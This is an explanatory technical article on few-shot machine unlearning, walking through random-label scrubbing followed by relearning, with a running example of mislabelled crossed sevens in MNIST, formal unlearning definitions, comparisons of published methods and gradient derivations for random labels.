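# Few-shot unlearning by scrubbing: random labels on the data to be forgotten, then relearning from an earlier checkpoint

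## What the method tries to remove and what it must keep

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of some training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Few-shot unlearning is harder because the person doing the removal can identify only a handful of the unwanted examples but wants to remove the effect of all the unwanted examples. One approach, scrubbing, briefly trains the model on the unwanted examples with random labels, then trains it on data that may stay.

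Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits is trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Hundreds of crossed sevens, which have a bar through the stem, were labelled 2 in the training data, and someone has since found a few of them but not the rest. In *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) planted this fault, and the network they trained on the data reached 99.4% accuracy on the other digits and 0.0% on crossed sevens.

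### How the fault gets into the weights

In supervised training, every example is a pair: an input $x$ (here an image) and a label $y$ (here a digit). The model turns the input into a probability for each possible label, and what it computes depends on its weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model does on one example, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label in the data. Training lowers the average over all $N$ examples:

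$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives a label probability 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives the label probability 0.01. A crossed seven labelled 2 therefore has a high loss at first, and training changes the weights until the model classifies it as a 2. The loss does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Training proceeds in many small steps, and one full pass through the data is called an epoch. Engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The finished model, before any unlearning, is called the original model.

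Deleting the bad images from the disk does not change these weights. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) notes that deleting a personal record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not remove its influence on existing ones, from which attackers can sometimes extract information about particular training points.

The whole training set is $D$. The forget set $F$ contains the training examples whose influence the method should remove, which here are all the crossed sevens labelled 2. The known examples $K$ are the few members of $F$ that someone has found. The retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else, including the genuine twos and the ordinary uncrossed sevens. These two groups make the removal delicate, because a crossed seven in $F$ looks much like an uncrossed one and has the same label as every genuine 2.

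The hard part of unlearning is keeping the model useful. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that adding enough random noise to the weights removes all information about the forget set, but also everything else that made the model useful. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) defines utility as accuracy on the retained data and generalisation to new data.

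### The retrained reference

The obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch on $R$ alone. $F$ cannot influence this model, called the retrained reference, so it is the standard for every method that needs less compute.

A model can forget an example and still classify it correctly. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from the training data of a face classifier, and did the same for a classifier of everyday objects. The networks they retrained without those images misclassified only 15.3% and 19.3% of them, respectively. They classified the rest correctly because those images were similar enough to the remaining training data. An unlearning method that drove the error to 100% would have moved the model further from the retrained networks, which are the reference.

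The same thing happens with the digits. When Yoon and colleagues trained a network without any crossed sevens, it classified 74.5% of crossed sevens as 7. Perfect removal therefore corrects only about three quarters of the mistakes in the running example. The figure is also unstable. In some of their training set-ups, the reference network's predictions on crossed sevens changed back and forth from epoch to epoch, because the remaining data doesn't determine how to classify a crossed seven.

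The trouble with retraining is the amount of computation it requires. Neel and colleagues speak of an "enormous computational cost" if a company retrains for every deletion request, and Kurmanji and colleagues consider retraining unviable for deep networks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls an exact match with retraining infeasible for large language models. It says the same of SISA, a scheme that splits the training data into parts and keeps intermediate checkpoints, so that a deletion means redoing only some of the training. The few-shot case adds a problem that more computation can't solve, because retraining on $R$ requires knowing which images belong to it.

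### The formal definition

Training involves chance. The initial weights are random and so is the order of the examples, which means that two runs on the same data end in slightly different models. Write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the random model that training on $D$ produces, and $\mathcal{U}$ for an unlearning algorithm that takes this model, the forget set and the data. Neel and colleagues gave the standard definition, which in its simplest form runs as follows. The algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $F \subset D$ and every set $M$ of possible models,

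$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F, D) \in M] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F, D) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in M] + \delta$$

The inequalities mean that, for any property a model might have, the chance that the unlearned model has it must equal the chance that a retrained model has it, up to a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small allowance $\delta$. For example, suppose 75% of retraining runs produce a model that classifies this crossed seven as 7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, applying the inequalities to this property and to its opposite shows that the unlearned model's chance of having it must be between roughly 71% and 78%. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

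The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a framework for limiting what an algorithm's output reveals about any one person's data. Neel and colleagues could prove that their algorithms satisfy the definition because they worked with convex models, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of the loss. Deep networks lack that property, and random-label training has no such proof. The definition is therefore a target for scrubbing, and experiments can check only approximately whether scrubbing meets it.

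Researchers disagree about whether matching a retrained model is the right target. Kurmanji and colleagues cite work showing that training on two datasets with no examples in common can yield almost the same weights, so ending up close to a retrained model's weights does not prove that the data is gone. They also cite work showing that retraining with different settings produces different weights, so a model may differ from one particular retrained model and still have forgotten the data. Both objections are strongest when a single set of weights is compared with another. The definition weakens them by fixing the training algorithm and comparing whole distributions, though the choice of training settings remains arbitrary.

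### Untraining and unlearning

The definition takes the forget set as given. In the running example nobody can supply it, and this turns out to change the problem. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the literature has been using one word for two tasks. Their argument starts from an old distinction in statistics. Training lowers the error on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers the error on the distribution those examples came from. They propose to split the reverse operation in the same way:

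- Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples someone hands over. Its reference is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus K)$, a model trained on everything except those examples.
- Unlearning removes the whole group, concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Its reference is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$, a model that never trained on any member of the group.

(They write $S$ for $K$ and $S^{\text{full}}$ for $F$, and it is the small set $S$ that they call the forget set.)

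A picture of a dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The original model classifies every shape correctly, and someone asks to remove two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong and still classifies the other shapes correctly. The picture assumes that a model never trained on circles or stars would misclassify them all. This does not always hold, since the network trained without crossed sevens still classified most of them correctly.

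Yoon and colleagues happen to have measured the gap between the two references. In a companion experiment the crossed sevens carried their correct label, 7, and the aim was to make the model forget them. The researchers retrained from scratch after removing different shares of the group:

| Crossed sevens removed before retraining | Accuracy on crossed sevens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.5% |
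| One image | 97.8% |
| 3% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 94.2% |
| All | 74.5% |

The fluctuation in the first few rows is probably variation between training runs. Removing 3% of the group, which is what Yoon and colleagues mean by few-shot, had no visible effect, so even perfect untraining of the known examples would have left the model as it was.

Similarly, a model retrained without the known mislabelled sevens still trains on hundreds of crossed sevens labelled 2, so it will probably keep classifying them as 2. An algorithm could satisfy the formal definition perfectly, with $K$ in place of $F$, without correcting the fault. Few-shot unlearning is therefore unlearning in the new sense, and Triantafillou and colleagues classify it that way, citing the work of Yoon and colleagues as an example. The two problems are the same when $K$ contains all of $F$.

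Even under the new definition, a few examples do not determine the group, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Five crossed sevens labelled 2 could represent all crossed sevens with that label, all mislabelled digits, or everything one careless annotator labelled. Yoon and colleagues take the group to be whatever resembles the known examples, so the definition of success depends partly on how resemblance is measured.

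Not everyone would call this task unlearning. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026; a different Yoon) want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, which is roughly what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They worry that researchers who drop the retrained reference end up rewarding models that merely withhold an answer. The crossed sevens are a borderline case because they form a definite subset of the data with a valid retrained reference, but only the experimenter who planted them can compute that reference.

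### The method in brief

In the digit example, the method starts by loading a saved state of the model, the starting checkpoint. It replaces the label 2 on each known crossed seven with a random digit and trains on these images for a few epochs, to break the link between a crossed seven and the answer 2. It then relearns by training on retained data with its ordinary labels, to repair whatever the random labels damaged. The random-label phase followed by relearning comes from Yoon and colleagues, who start from the finished original model and run both phases on synthetic images, because they assume the training data is no longer available. Going back to an earlier checkpoint comes from a separate line of work that includes SISA. If relearning uses the real data, the undiscovered crossed sevens are still in it, labelled 2, and the model will learn the mistake again unless something filters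 them out.

### What people want it for

In the running example, the owner wants to remove the influence of wrong labels. This is untraining if the owner has a complete list of them, and unlearning if the owner has found only some.

Private data was the original motive for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024) says that the European "right to be forgotten" worked well for records stored in an orderly way, such as links in a search engine, but that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. A deletion request that lists every record calls for untraining. The task becomes a few-shot problem when the list is incomplete. Yoon and colleagues explain that this can happen when a developer trains on many randomly cropped copies of each photograph without logging them, or on a stream of data that nobody stored.

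Another target is unwanted behaviour observed in a few cases, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), dangerous knowledge or the imitation of an artist's style. Removing it counts as unlearning because the available examples are samples of the behaviour. The retrained reference is less clearly defined for language models, because researchers often do not control the original training data, and the examples they use may never have been part of it. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses few-shot unlearning in language models, but uses model editing, which overwrites specific associations, instead of random labels.

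These uses also call for different end states. Kurmanji and colleagues note that someone removing a bias wants the model never to give the old answer again. For privacy, the model's error on the forgotten examples should be only as high as the retrained reference's, because an unusually high error can reveal that an example was in the training data.

### Two words with several meanings

Song, Yang and colleagues use "few-shot" differently in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, for a setting in which only a few retained examples and none of the forget set are available.

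"Scrubbing" has two meanings in work on unlearning. Here it means a short phase of training on random labels, as it does for Yoon and colleagues. They modelled the phase on Kim and Woo's *Efficient Two-stage Model Retraining for Machine Unlearning* (2022), who call their version "neutralization" and use deliberately chosen wrong labels. Golatkar and colleagues (2019) used "scrubbing" for a direct change to the weights that involves no labels. They add a computed shift and random noise, chosen so that nothing anyone could calculate from the weights would reveal whether the model had seen the forget set. They include random labels only as a baseline, which they call an incorrect method of forgetting. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), by the same researchers, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, extends their approach to attackers who see only the model's outputs.

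SCRUB, an algorithm by Kurmanji and colleagues, is different from random-label scrubbing. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy to match the teacher's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. It uses no random labels, so its results are not evidence about random-label scrubbing.

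## The few-shot procedure step by step

Without the training data, Yoon and colleagues have only the original model and the known examples. Their method generates substitute training data from the model and picks out the generated images that resemble the known examples. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) with those images relabelled or left out.

Yoon, Nam and colleagues first posed the problem in a workshop abstract, *Few-Shot Unlearning*. Their longer paper uses $\rho$ for the known share of the forget set, so that $|K| \approx \rho|F|$. The method has to work without knowing $\rho$.

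They complain that most earlier methods have a setting, usually written $\lambda$, for how strongly to remove the forget set. Without training data, there is no way to check whether a given $\lambda$ removes too little or too much. They demonstrated this with the noise-based method of Golatkar and colleagues on a digit classifier that was supposed to forget every 9. With a cautious $\lambda$, the classifier still got 98.1% of the nines right. With an aggressive one, accuracy fell to 0.8% on the nines but also to 13.7% on the other digits. No value in between came close to the result they wanted, even though every 9 in the training data was known.

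The method changed between versions of the paper. The 2022 version generates the images and filters them, but doesn't use random labels. The March 2023 revision keeps those two steps and adds scrubbing. A further version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

### Generating a substitute for the training data

Model inversion means reconstructing plausible training inputs from a trained model. Yoon and colleagues train a second network, a generator $G$, which takes random noise $z$ and a requested label $y$ and outputs an image $G(z,y)$. Engineers usually train such a generator against another network that compares its images with real ones. Here there are no real images apart from the known examples, so the original model has to supply the whole training signal. Its weights $w_o$ stay fixed while the generator's weights change to lower a sum of five losses:

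$$\ell = \ell_{\text{ent}} + 0.03\,\ell_{\text{aug}} + \ell_{\text{div}} + 10\,\ell_{\text{bn}} + 3\,\ell_{\text{tv}}$$

- The entropy loss $\ell_{\text{ent}}$ is the cross-entropy $-\log p_{w_o}(y \mid G(z,y))$. It is low when the original model gives the image the requested label. On its own it would allow a lot of rubbish, because classifiers assign confident labels to many patterns that no person would recognise.
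- The augmentation loss $\ell_{\text{aug}}$ compares the model's output on an image with its output on flipped, rotated or cropped copies, and adds up the squared differences. The original model trained on such copies, so its answer should hardly change if the image resembles a training image.
- The diversity loss $\ell_{\text{div}}$ penalises the generator for producing similar images from different noise. Otherwise it could return the same perfect 2 every time.
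- The batch normalisation loss $\ell_{\text{bn}}$ uses something the training data left behind. Many image networks contain layers that rescale the signals passing through them, and these layers store the average mean $\hat\mu_l$ and variance $\hat\sigma_l^2$ of the signals they received during training. The loss is $\sum_l \|\mu_l - \hat\mu_l\|^2 + \|\sigma_l^2 - \hat\sigma_l^2\|^2$, where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the same quantities for a batch of generated images at layer $l$.
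- The total variation loss $\ell_{\text{tv}}$ adds up squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images.

Of the four loss terms that Yoon and colleagues tested in the 2022 version, only the batch normalisation loss was indispensable. They removed one term at a time and then tried to make the classifier forget the digit 9. They always kept the entropy loss, because the generator cannot do without it. Without the batch normalisation loss, the generated images looked unrealistic and the classifier still recognised 93.5% of nines. When they removed any one of the other three terms, the classifier recognised no nines, and its accuracy on the other digits stayed near 99%. They report a small advantage for the full set of losses, but this is doubtful because the numbers are identical to those of a variant with a pre-trained generator. Because the method needs the batch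 normalisation loss, it depends on the network having batch normalisation layers. LeNet5, a small older network, had none, so they had to add them before training it.

The generator's output also has to include the unwanted images. In the running example, the generator has to draw crossed sevens when someone requests a 2, because the original model classifies crossed sevens as twos. None of the five losses ensures this. A generator that draws a good variety of genuine twos would have low losses, but the filter would have no unwanted images to find.

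Yoon and colleagues also trained a generator on a larger network, ResNet-50, and used the generator's images to make two ResNet-18 networks forget the digit 9. The ResNet-18 networks still recognised 31% and 41% of nines, with large variation between runs, compared with less than 1% when the generators were trained on the ResNet-18 networks themselves. The researchers attribute this to the ResNet-50 generator having produced only a few nines.

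Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating data to delete it may seem a strange way to protect privacy, but reply that the method works with rough images.

### Finding the images that resemble the known examples

Before looking for crossed sevens, the method filters out poor images, keeping only those that the original model classifies confidently and gives the same label when they are flipped, rotated or cropped. "Confidently" means that the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is below 0.5. With ten classes, this is roughly the entropy of an output with 0.91 on one label and 0.01 on each other label. Raising or lowering the threshold reduced accuracy by about a point at most. The method labels each remaining image with the model's full list of probabilities, and these images form the proxy dataset $\tilde D$.

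The filter then compares each proxy image with the known examples. It does not compare pixels, since two crossed sevens in slightly different positions share few of them. It compares features, the numbers that the original model computes for an image in its last convolutional layer, shortly before it decides on a label. If $h(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$, the score of the image is

$$s(x) = \sum_{x_k \in K} \kappa\big(h(x), h(x_k)\big)$$

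Here $\kappa$ is a radial basis function kernel, which is close to 1 when two sets of features are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A proxy image close to several known examples therefore gets a high score.

The next step is to choose a cut-off score that separates the look-alikes from the other images. The sorted scores form a curve, which bends sharply where the look-alikes begin if they are a distinct group. An algorithm finds this bend, called the knee, and uses it as the cut-off. Images on the look-alikes' side form $\tilde F$, the proxy for the forget set, and the rest form $\tilde R$, the proxy for the retain set. A person can also check the images around the cut-off and move it, which is an advantage over methods that work directly on the weights.

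The filter misses some images it should catch and catches some it shouldn't. When the target was the digit 9, it caught all the generated nines, but also images of other digits that looked like a 9. It did worse with LeNet5 on a task with mislabelled sevens. Accuracy on the rest of the data fell by less than a point, to 98.4%, when 3% of those sevens were known, but fell to 89.3% when all of them were known. Yoon and colleagues suspect that LeNet5 computes too few features to separate the sevens from everything else. The filter's score is a sum over the known examples, so with features this coarse, a longer list may bring in more images that should be kept.

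### Deciding what should happen to them

After finding the look-alikes, the user still has to specify what the model should do with a crossed seven from now on. The revised paper calls this the intention behind the request and distinguishes four possible intentions.

To *erase*, the method relearns on $\tilde R$ only. This is the closest equivalent to deleting the forget set and retraining.

To *imitate an untrained model*, the method aims for the outputs of a network that never trained on such images. The reported results for this intention conflict, with accuracy on the group to be forgotten at 31.1% in one table and 77.7% in another.

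With a *negative label*, the method keeps the look-alikes but sets the probability of the old answer to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. If the original model gives a generated crossed seven probabilities of 0.90 for 2, 0.08 for 7 and 0.02 for 3, the new probabilities are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The 2022 version used negative labels for every task.

With a *correct label*, someone supplies the right answer, and the look-alikes go back into the training data as sevens.

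Scrubbing is used for the erase intention because fine-tuning on $\tilde R$ provides no signal to change the model's answer on crossed sevens, since no image in $\tilde R$ resembles one. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because the new network never learned the wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that relearning on $\tilde R$ alone can fail when the original model has fitted the forget set closely, which is why they put the look-alikes back with the old label at zero. The negative and correct labels directly contradict the old answer, so a separate scrubbing phase is less necessary with them.

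### Scrubbing, then relearning

In the first few epochs of fine-tuning, the scrubbing phase trains the model on the generated look-alikes with random labels. The relearning phase then trains it on $\tilde R$ with the labels that the original model assigned to those images.

An ablation, an experiment that leaves out one component, gives the most direct evidence that the scrubbing phase is necessary. After relearning without scrubbing, the model still classified 96.14% of the group to be forgotten correctly, compared with 0.00% with scrubbing. This shows that scrubbing has an effect, at least when the model has to abandon a correct answer. A result of 0% is right for a whole class, because a network that never trained on trucks would not have learned to answer "truck", but it would be far too low for crossed sevens, most of which the retrained reference classifies correctly.

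These early epochs are from fine-tuning the finished model, not from the original training, so the results don't show whether starting from an earlier checkpoint would help.

The relearning step also has a weakness, because its labels come from the original model, which trained on the forget set. If the original model assigns some probability to 2 for an ordinary seven because it learned that crossed sevens are twos, the new model will learn the same confusion from that proxy image's label. The filter removes the most obvious cases, but no experiment in the 2022 version measures how much of this confusion remains.

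### Where the two phases come from

Golatkar and colleagues had used random labels as a baseline in 2019, before Yoon and colleagues adopted them. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh made them a method in its own right. To forget a class, they gave every example in it a random wrong label and trained the network briefly on the altered dataset. To forget a few selected examples, they replaced each one with a small number of copies that had random wrong labels. They trained on the retained and forgotten data together, so there was no separate repair phase.

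Kim and Woo wanted a model to do no better on the deleted images than random guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes. This differs from matching a model retrained without those images. They knew that a network never trained on an image may still classify it correctly, but decided not to allow this. They argued that accuracy below chance also indicates that the model retains information about the data.

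The first stage, neutralization, runs the original model on the images in the deletion request. For each true class, it averages the model's outputs and relabels the images as the class with the lowest average. For example, if 6 has the lowest average output across the images of 7s, every 7 in the request is relabelled as a 6. No two classes get the same wrong label. The model then trains on the relabelled images until its accuracy on them drops below chance.

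The second stage trains on the retained data, with the original model as a teacher. This is knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's probabilities as well as the labels in the data. For the first ten epochs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ measures the disagreement with the teacher. After that only the cross-entropy remains. Yoon and colleagues kept the order of the two stages but replaced the chosen wrong labels with random ones, and the real data with generated images.

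Kim and Woo tested their method on six image collections, with requests to delete up to 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached 41.9% accuracy on test images, compared with 38.2% for networks trained from scratch without the deleted data. On photographs of skin lesions, it reached 74.4%, compared with 68.4%. They take this as a sign that their method is better. But if the aim is to match a retrained model, higher accuracy is a discrepancy, and part of the gain may come from a teacher model that had trained on the deleted images.

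The savings in computation are also uncertain, because the neutralization phase is not always short. On the skin lesions, the neutralized model reached its best validation accuracy after 29 epochs on average, while a network trained from scratch needed about 78, but the 29 epochs do not include neutralization. For a request covering 4% of the data, it took 3,535 passes over the requested images to bring accuracy on them to zero, as much work as about 141 passes over the full dataset. Stopping when accuracy fell to chance would be quicker, and on most of the other collections the phase took a few dozen passes at most.

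Kim and Woo also compared the least likely wrong label with the most likely one. They measured accuracy on flipped and cropped versions of the deleted images:

| Wrong label used | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 4.2% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Most likely wrong class | 11.3% | 9.5% | 6.1% |

These are averages over the six collections. Kim and Woo prefer the least likely label because it produces the lower numbers, and accuracy was below chance on every collection. By their own argument this is not success, because a model that gives the right answer less often than chance still contains information about it. They concede that chance-level accuracy is a weak guarantee where personal information matters.

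### How well the procedure works

In their revised paper, Yoon and colleagues test removing the mislabelled crossed sevens from the running example, the correctly labelled ones from the companion experiment, and the whole "truck" class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They run each test once with the whole forget set known and once with 3% of it known.

On the mislabelled sevens, the results depend heavily on what the unlearning is intended to achieve. After scrubbing and relearning, the model classified only 7.0% of crossed sevens as 7, compared with 74.5% for the retrained reference and 100% with corrected labels.

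The low figure of 7.0% is roughly what guessing would achieve, which makes sense because the scrubbed model has little from which to learn that crossed sevens are sevens. Random labels break the link between crossed sevens and the digit 2, but 7 comes up no more often than any other digit. A network trained from scratch learns what a 7 looks like from thousands of ordinary ones and has learned nothing that conflicts with it, so it classifies most crossed sevens as sevens. The scrubbed model instead starts from features that the original training shaped to group crossed sevens with twos. The images it relearns from exclude everything close to a crossed seven, and some ordinary sevens are probably excluded too, as happened to the digits that looked like nines.

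The procedure removes the wrong answer without restoring the answer that retraining would have given, so it falls 67 points short of the formal definition. Corrected labels overshoot it, because they add knowledge that was never in the training data. An owner who only wants the digits read correctly should still use them. Corrected labels require someone who knows the right answer, which is easy for a 7 but may be impossible for a privacy request.

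The test on mislabelled sevens in the 2022 version gave much better results, for a reason that has little to do with forgetting. The experimenters drew the labels at random from 2, 3 and 7, so about a third of them were right, and the original model already classified 38.0% of the test images in this group as 7. Setting the wrong labels to zero therefore leaves 7 as the likely next prediction. The table shows this test and two others from the 2022 version, all run without scrubbing. The fine-tuning column shows the original model after further training on the *real* retain set, which Yoon and colleagues treated as the ideal result.

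| Forget set | Accuracy on | Original model | Fine-tuned on real retain set | Method, all examples known | Method, 3% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nines | Other digits | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| | Nines | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Mislabelled sevens | Remaining data | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| | Mislabelled sevens | 38.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| All trucks | Other classes | 93.2% | 93.5% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
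| | Trucks | 96.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The last two columns are almost the same throughout, which is the best evidence for the few-shot claim. The filter needs the known examples only to locate the data to be forgotten, and a small sample does that nearly as well as the full set. The sample isn't tiny, however, since 3% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of trucks is 150 images. The smallest sample was five points, a quarter of the forget set, in a toy problem with 100 points in a plane. Those five were enough to produce a classifier almost identical to the ideal one.

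In the revised experiments, removing the trucks also lowered accuracy on the other nine classes from 92.7% to 86.4%. Judging by the table, the generated images seem mainly responsible. Fine-tuning on real photographs from the same starting point did not reduce accuracy, but using generated ones reduced it by more than four points, even without scrubbing. Yoon and colleagues admit that their generated photographs are less clear than their generated digits. A pre-trained generator, which should produce better images, recovered about one point. The loss in the revised experiments is larger, at 6.3 points. Random labels may account for some of the difference, but too much else changed between the versions to say how much.

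### What later methods change

Inverting a classifier can recover only what its labels reveal. De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025) study a case where this rules out reconstruction in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*. A network estimates age or facial attributes from photographs, the training photographs no longer exist, and a person asks to be forgotten. No output of the network corresponds to that person, so there is no label from which to generate their face. The person supplies one photograph the network has never seen, and the method should remove the influence of all their training photographs.

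De Min and colleagues prepare for this while the training data still exists. They train a small additional network $h_\phi$ whose output serves as a loss for unlearning. Again and again they pretend that some people have asked to be forgotten, set one photograph of each aside, take a single training step with the learned loss, and check the result on the other photographs of the same people. They adjust $\phi$ until the model's loss on those photographs is about the same as on photographs of strangers. When a real request arrives, with a set $S$ of photographs, unlearning is one step of size $\eta$:

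$$w_u = w_o - \eta\,\nabla_w h_\phi\big(f_{w_o}(S)\big)$$

The method uses neither random labels nor relearning, and it forgot little in a test on an age classifier trained on family photographs. When five people asked to be removed, the original model was right on 99.3% of their images, a retrained model on 70.0%, and the unlearned model on 98.5%. With ten people, the unlearned model's accuracy on their images fell to 91.8%, against 76.8% for retraining, but its accuracy on the retained data also fell by more than three points. De Min and colleagues attribute the poor results to the large differences in age between pictures of the same person. On celebrity portraits, too, the unlearned model was further from the retrained one when the supplied photograph looked less like the person's training images. Any few-shot method faces this difficulty, because the known examples have to represent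 the rest.

Song and colleagues' "zero-glance" method does without the known examples as well. It is given only the class to forget and between 5% and 20% of the retained data. They argue that European law requires a company to delete personal data *before* it starts unlearning, so the method may not use any of the data to be forgotten. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* had argued that the month the law allows for deletion leaves enough time to use the data for unlearning first.

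This method reverses scrubbing by generating images that look nothing like the forgotten class to the original model and training the network to give them the forgotten label, so that "truck", for example, comes to mean something other than trucks. The erasure phase trains on these images and the retained images with a high learning rate (large training steps). The recovery phase then trains on the retained images alone with a low learning rate. On CIFAR-10, with one class to forget and a tenth of the retained data, accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten class and stayed at 87.5% on the others. When both phases used the high rate, accuracy on the other classes was 58.7%. When both used the low rate, accuracy on the forgotten class was still 33.2%.

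Song and colleagues found that the method of Yoon and colleagues did much worse. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget and 5% of the retained data, the model still recognised 27.5% of that class. But Song and colleagues had replaced the method's known examples with random noise, to satisfy their rule against using deleted data. A filter that searches for images resembling noise cannot find images of the class to be forgotten, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method works with a few real examples.

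Like the model editing of Lin and colleagues, *UnAct* (2026) does not use this kind of training. It intervenes in an image classifier's activations, the signals inside the network, without computing gradients. It also varies the number of known images from a few to the whole class, and scores every method by its distance from a retrained model, so forgetting too much or too little worsens the score.

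## How to randomise the labels and when to stop

The random labels used for scrubbing can come from all classes or from every class except the old label, and they can stay fixed or change every epoch. The training can use the forget examples alone or mix them with retained data. These choices determine what the model eventually predicts for a forgotten image and how fast it reaches that prediction, so they also affect when to stop.

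### The combined loss

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, a paper about low-power chips, give a standard loss for mixed training. They write it for a complete forget set. With only the known examples $K$, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,y)\in K} \log p_w(\tilde y \mid x)\; -\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

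Here $\tilde y$ is the random label that replaces $y$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retained data. In the methods that Yoon and colleagues criticised, $\lambda$ stood for the strength of removal. Setting $\lambda = 0$ means scrubbing on the forget examples alone, as Yoon and colleagues do before relearning.

The simplest way to mix is to shuffle both sets together and count every image once, which gives $\lambda = |R|/|K|$. If the forget set is a tenth of the training data, $\lambda$ is 9. With five known crossed sevens among the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $\lambda$ is about 12,000, and the random labels make up a tiny part of each epoch. So in the few-shot case, someone who mixes the data has to set $\lambda$ deliberately or repeat the known examples many times.

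### How a random label changes the output

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit and written $z_j$. The model turns the logits into probabilities with the formula $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Write the label as a list $q$ with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then

$$\ell = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j = -\sum_j q_j z_j + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

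Training lowers each logit whose gradient is positive and raises each one whose gradient is negative, until $p = q$.

Suppose there are only four classes, and the original model gives a crossed seven the probabilities $p = (0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, with the old label, 2, in first place. If the new label comes from all four classes, one draw in four returns the old label. Its gradient is $(-0.09, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, which slightly strengthens the old answer. Any other draw has a gradient of 0.91 on the old label and $-0.97$ on the class drawn. Averaged over many draws, the label is $q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ and the gradient is

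$$p - q = (0.66, -0.22, -0.22, -0.22)$$

The average gradient disappears when all four probabilities are 0.25, so the model settles at uniform guessing.

If the draw excludes the old label, the average label is $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and the gradient is $(0.91, -0.303, -0.303, -0.303)$. The push against the old label is over a third stronger than when the draw includes it, and it continues until the old label's probability is zero. The choice matters less when there are many classes. With a hundred classes, training moves the old label's probability towards 1% if the draw includes it and 0% if the draw excludes it.

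Both end points are usually too low. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods for image classifiers, and its retrained models on CIFAR-100 still classified 55% of the forgotten images correctly. This matters less for the mislabelled sevens, because their old label was wrong and the retrained reference gave it for at most about a quarter of them.

### Fixed labels and redrawn labels

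If each image gets one random label that never changes, there are no different labels to average over. Suppose the crossed seven's new label is the second class. The gradient is $(0.91, -0.97, 0.03, 0.03)$ at first and reaches zero only when the second class has probability 1. A network can reach this point by memorising the label, which replaces its old answer with a confident and arbitrary one. Cadet and colleagues cite earlier work showing that large networks easily fit randomly labelled images.

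Yoon and colleagues warn of a similar outcome when scrubbing is the only step. They say the model then often gives low-entropy outputs on the forgotten images, putting nearly all the probability on one class, and that attackers notice this. They do not say whether memorised labels are the cause, but memorised labels would have this effect.

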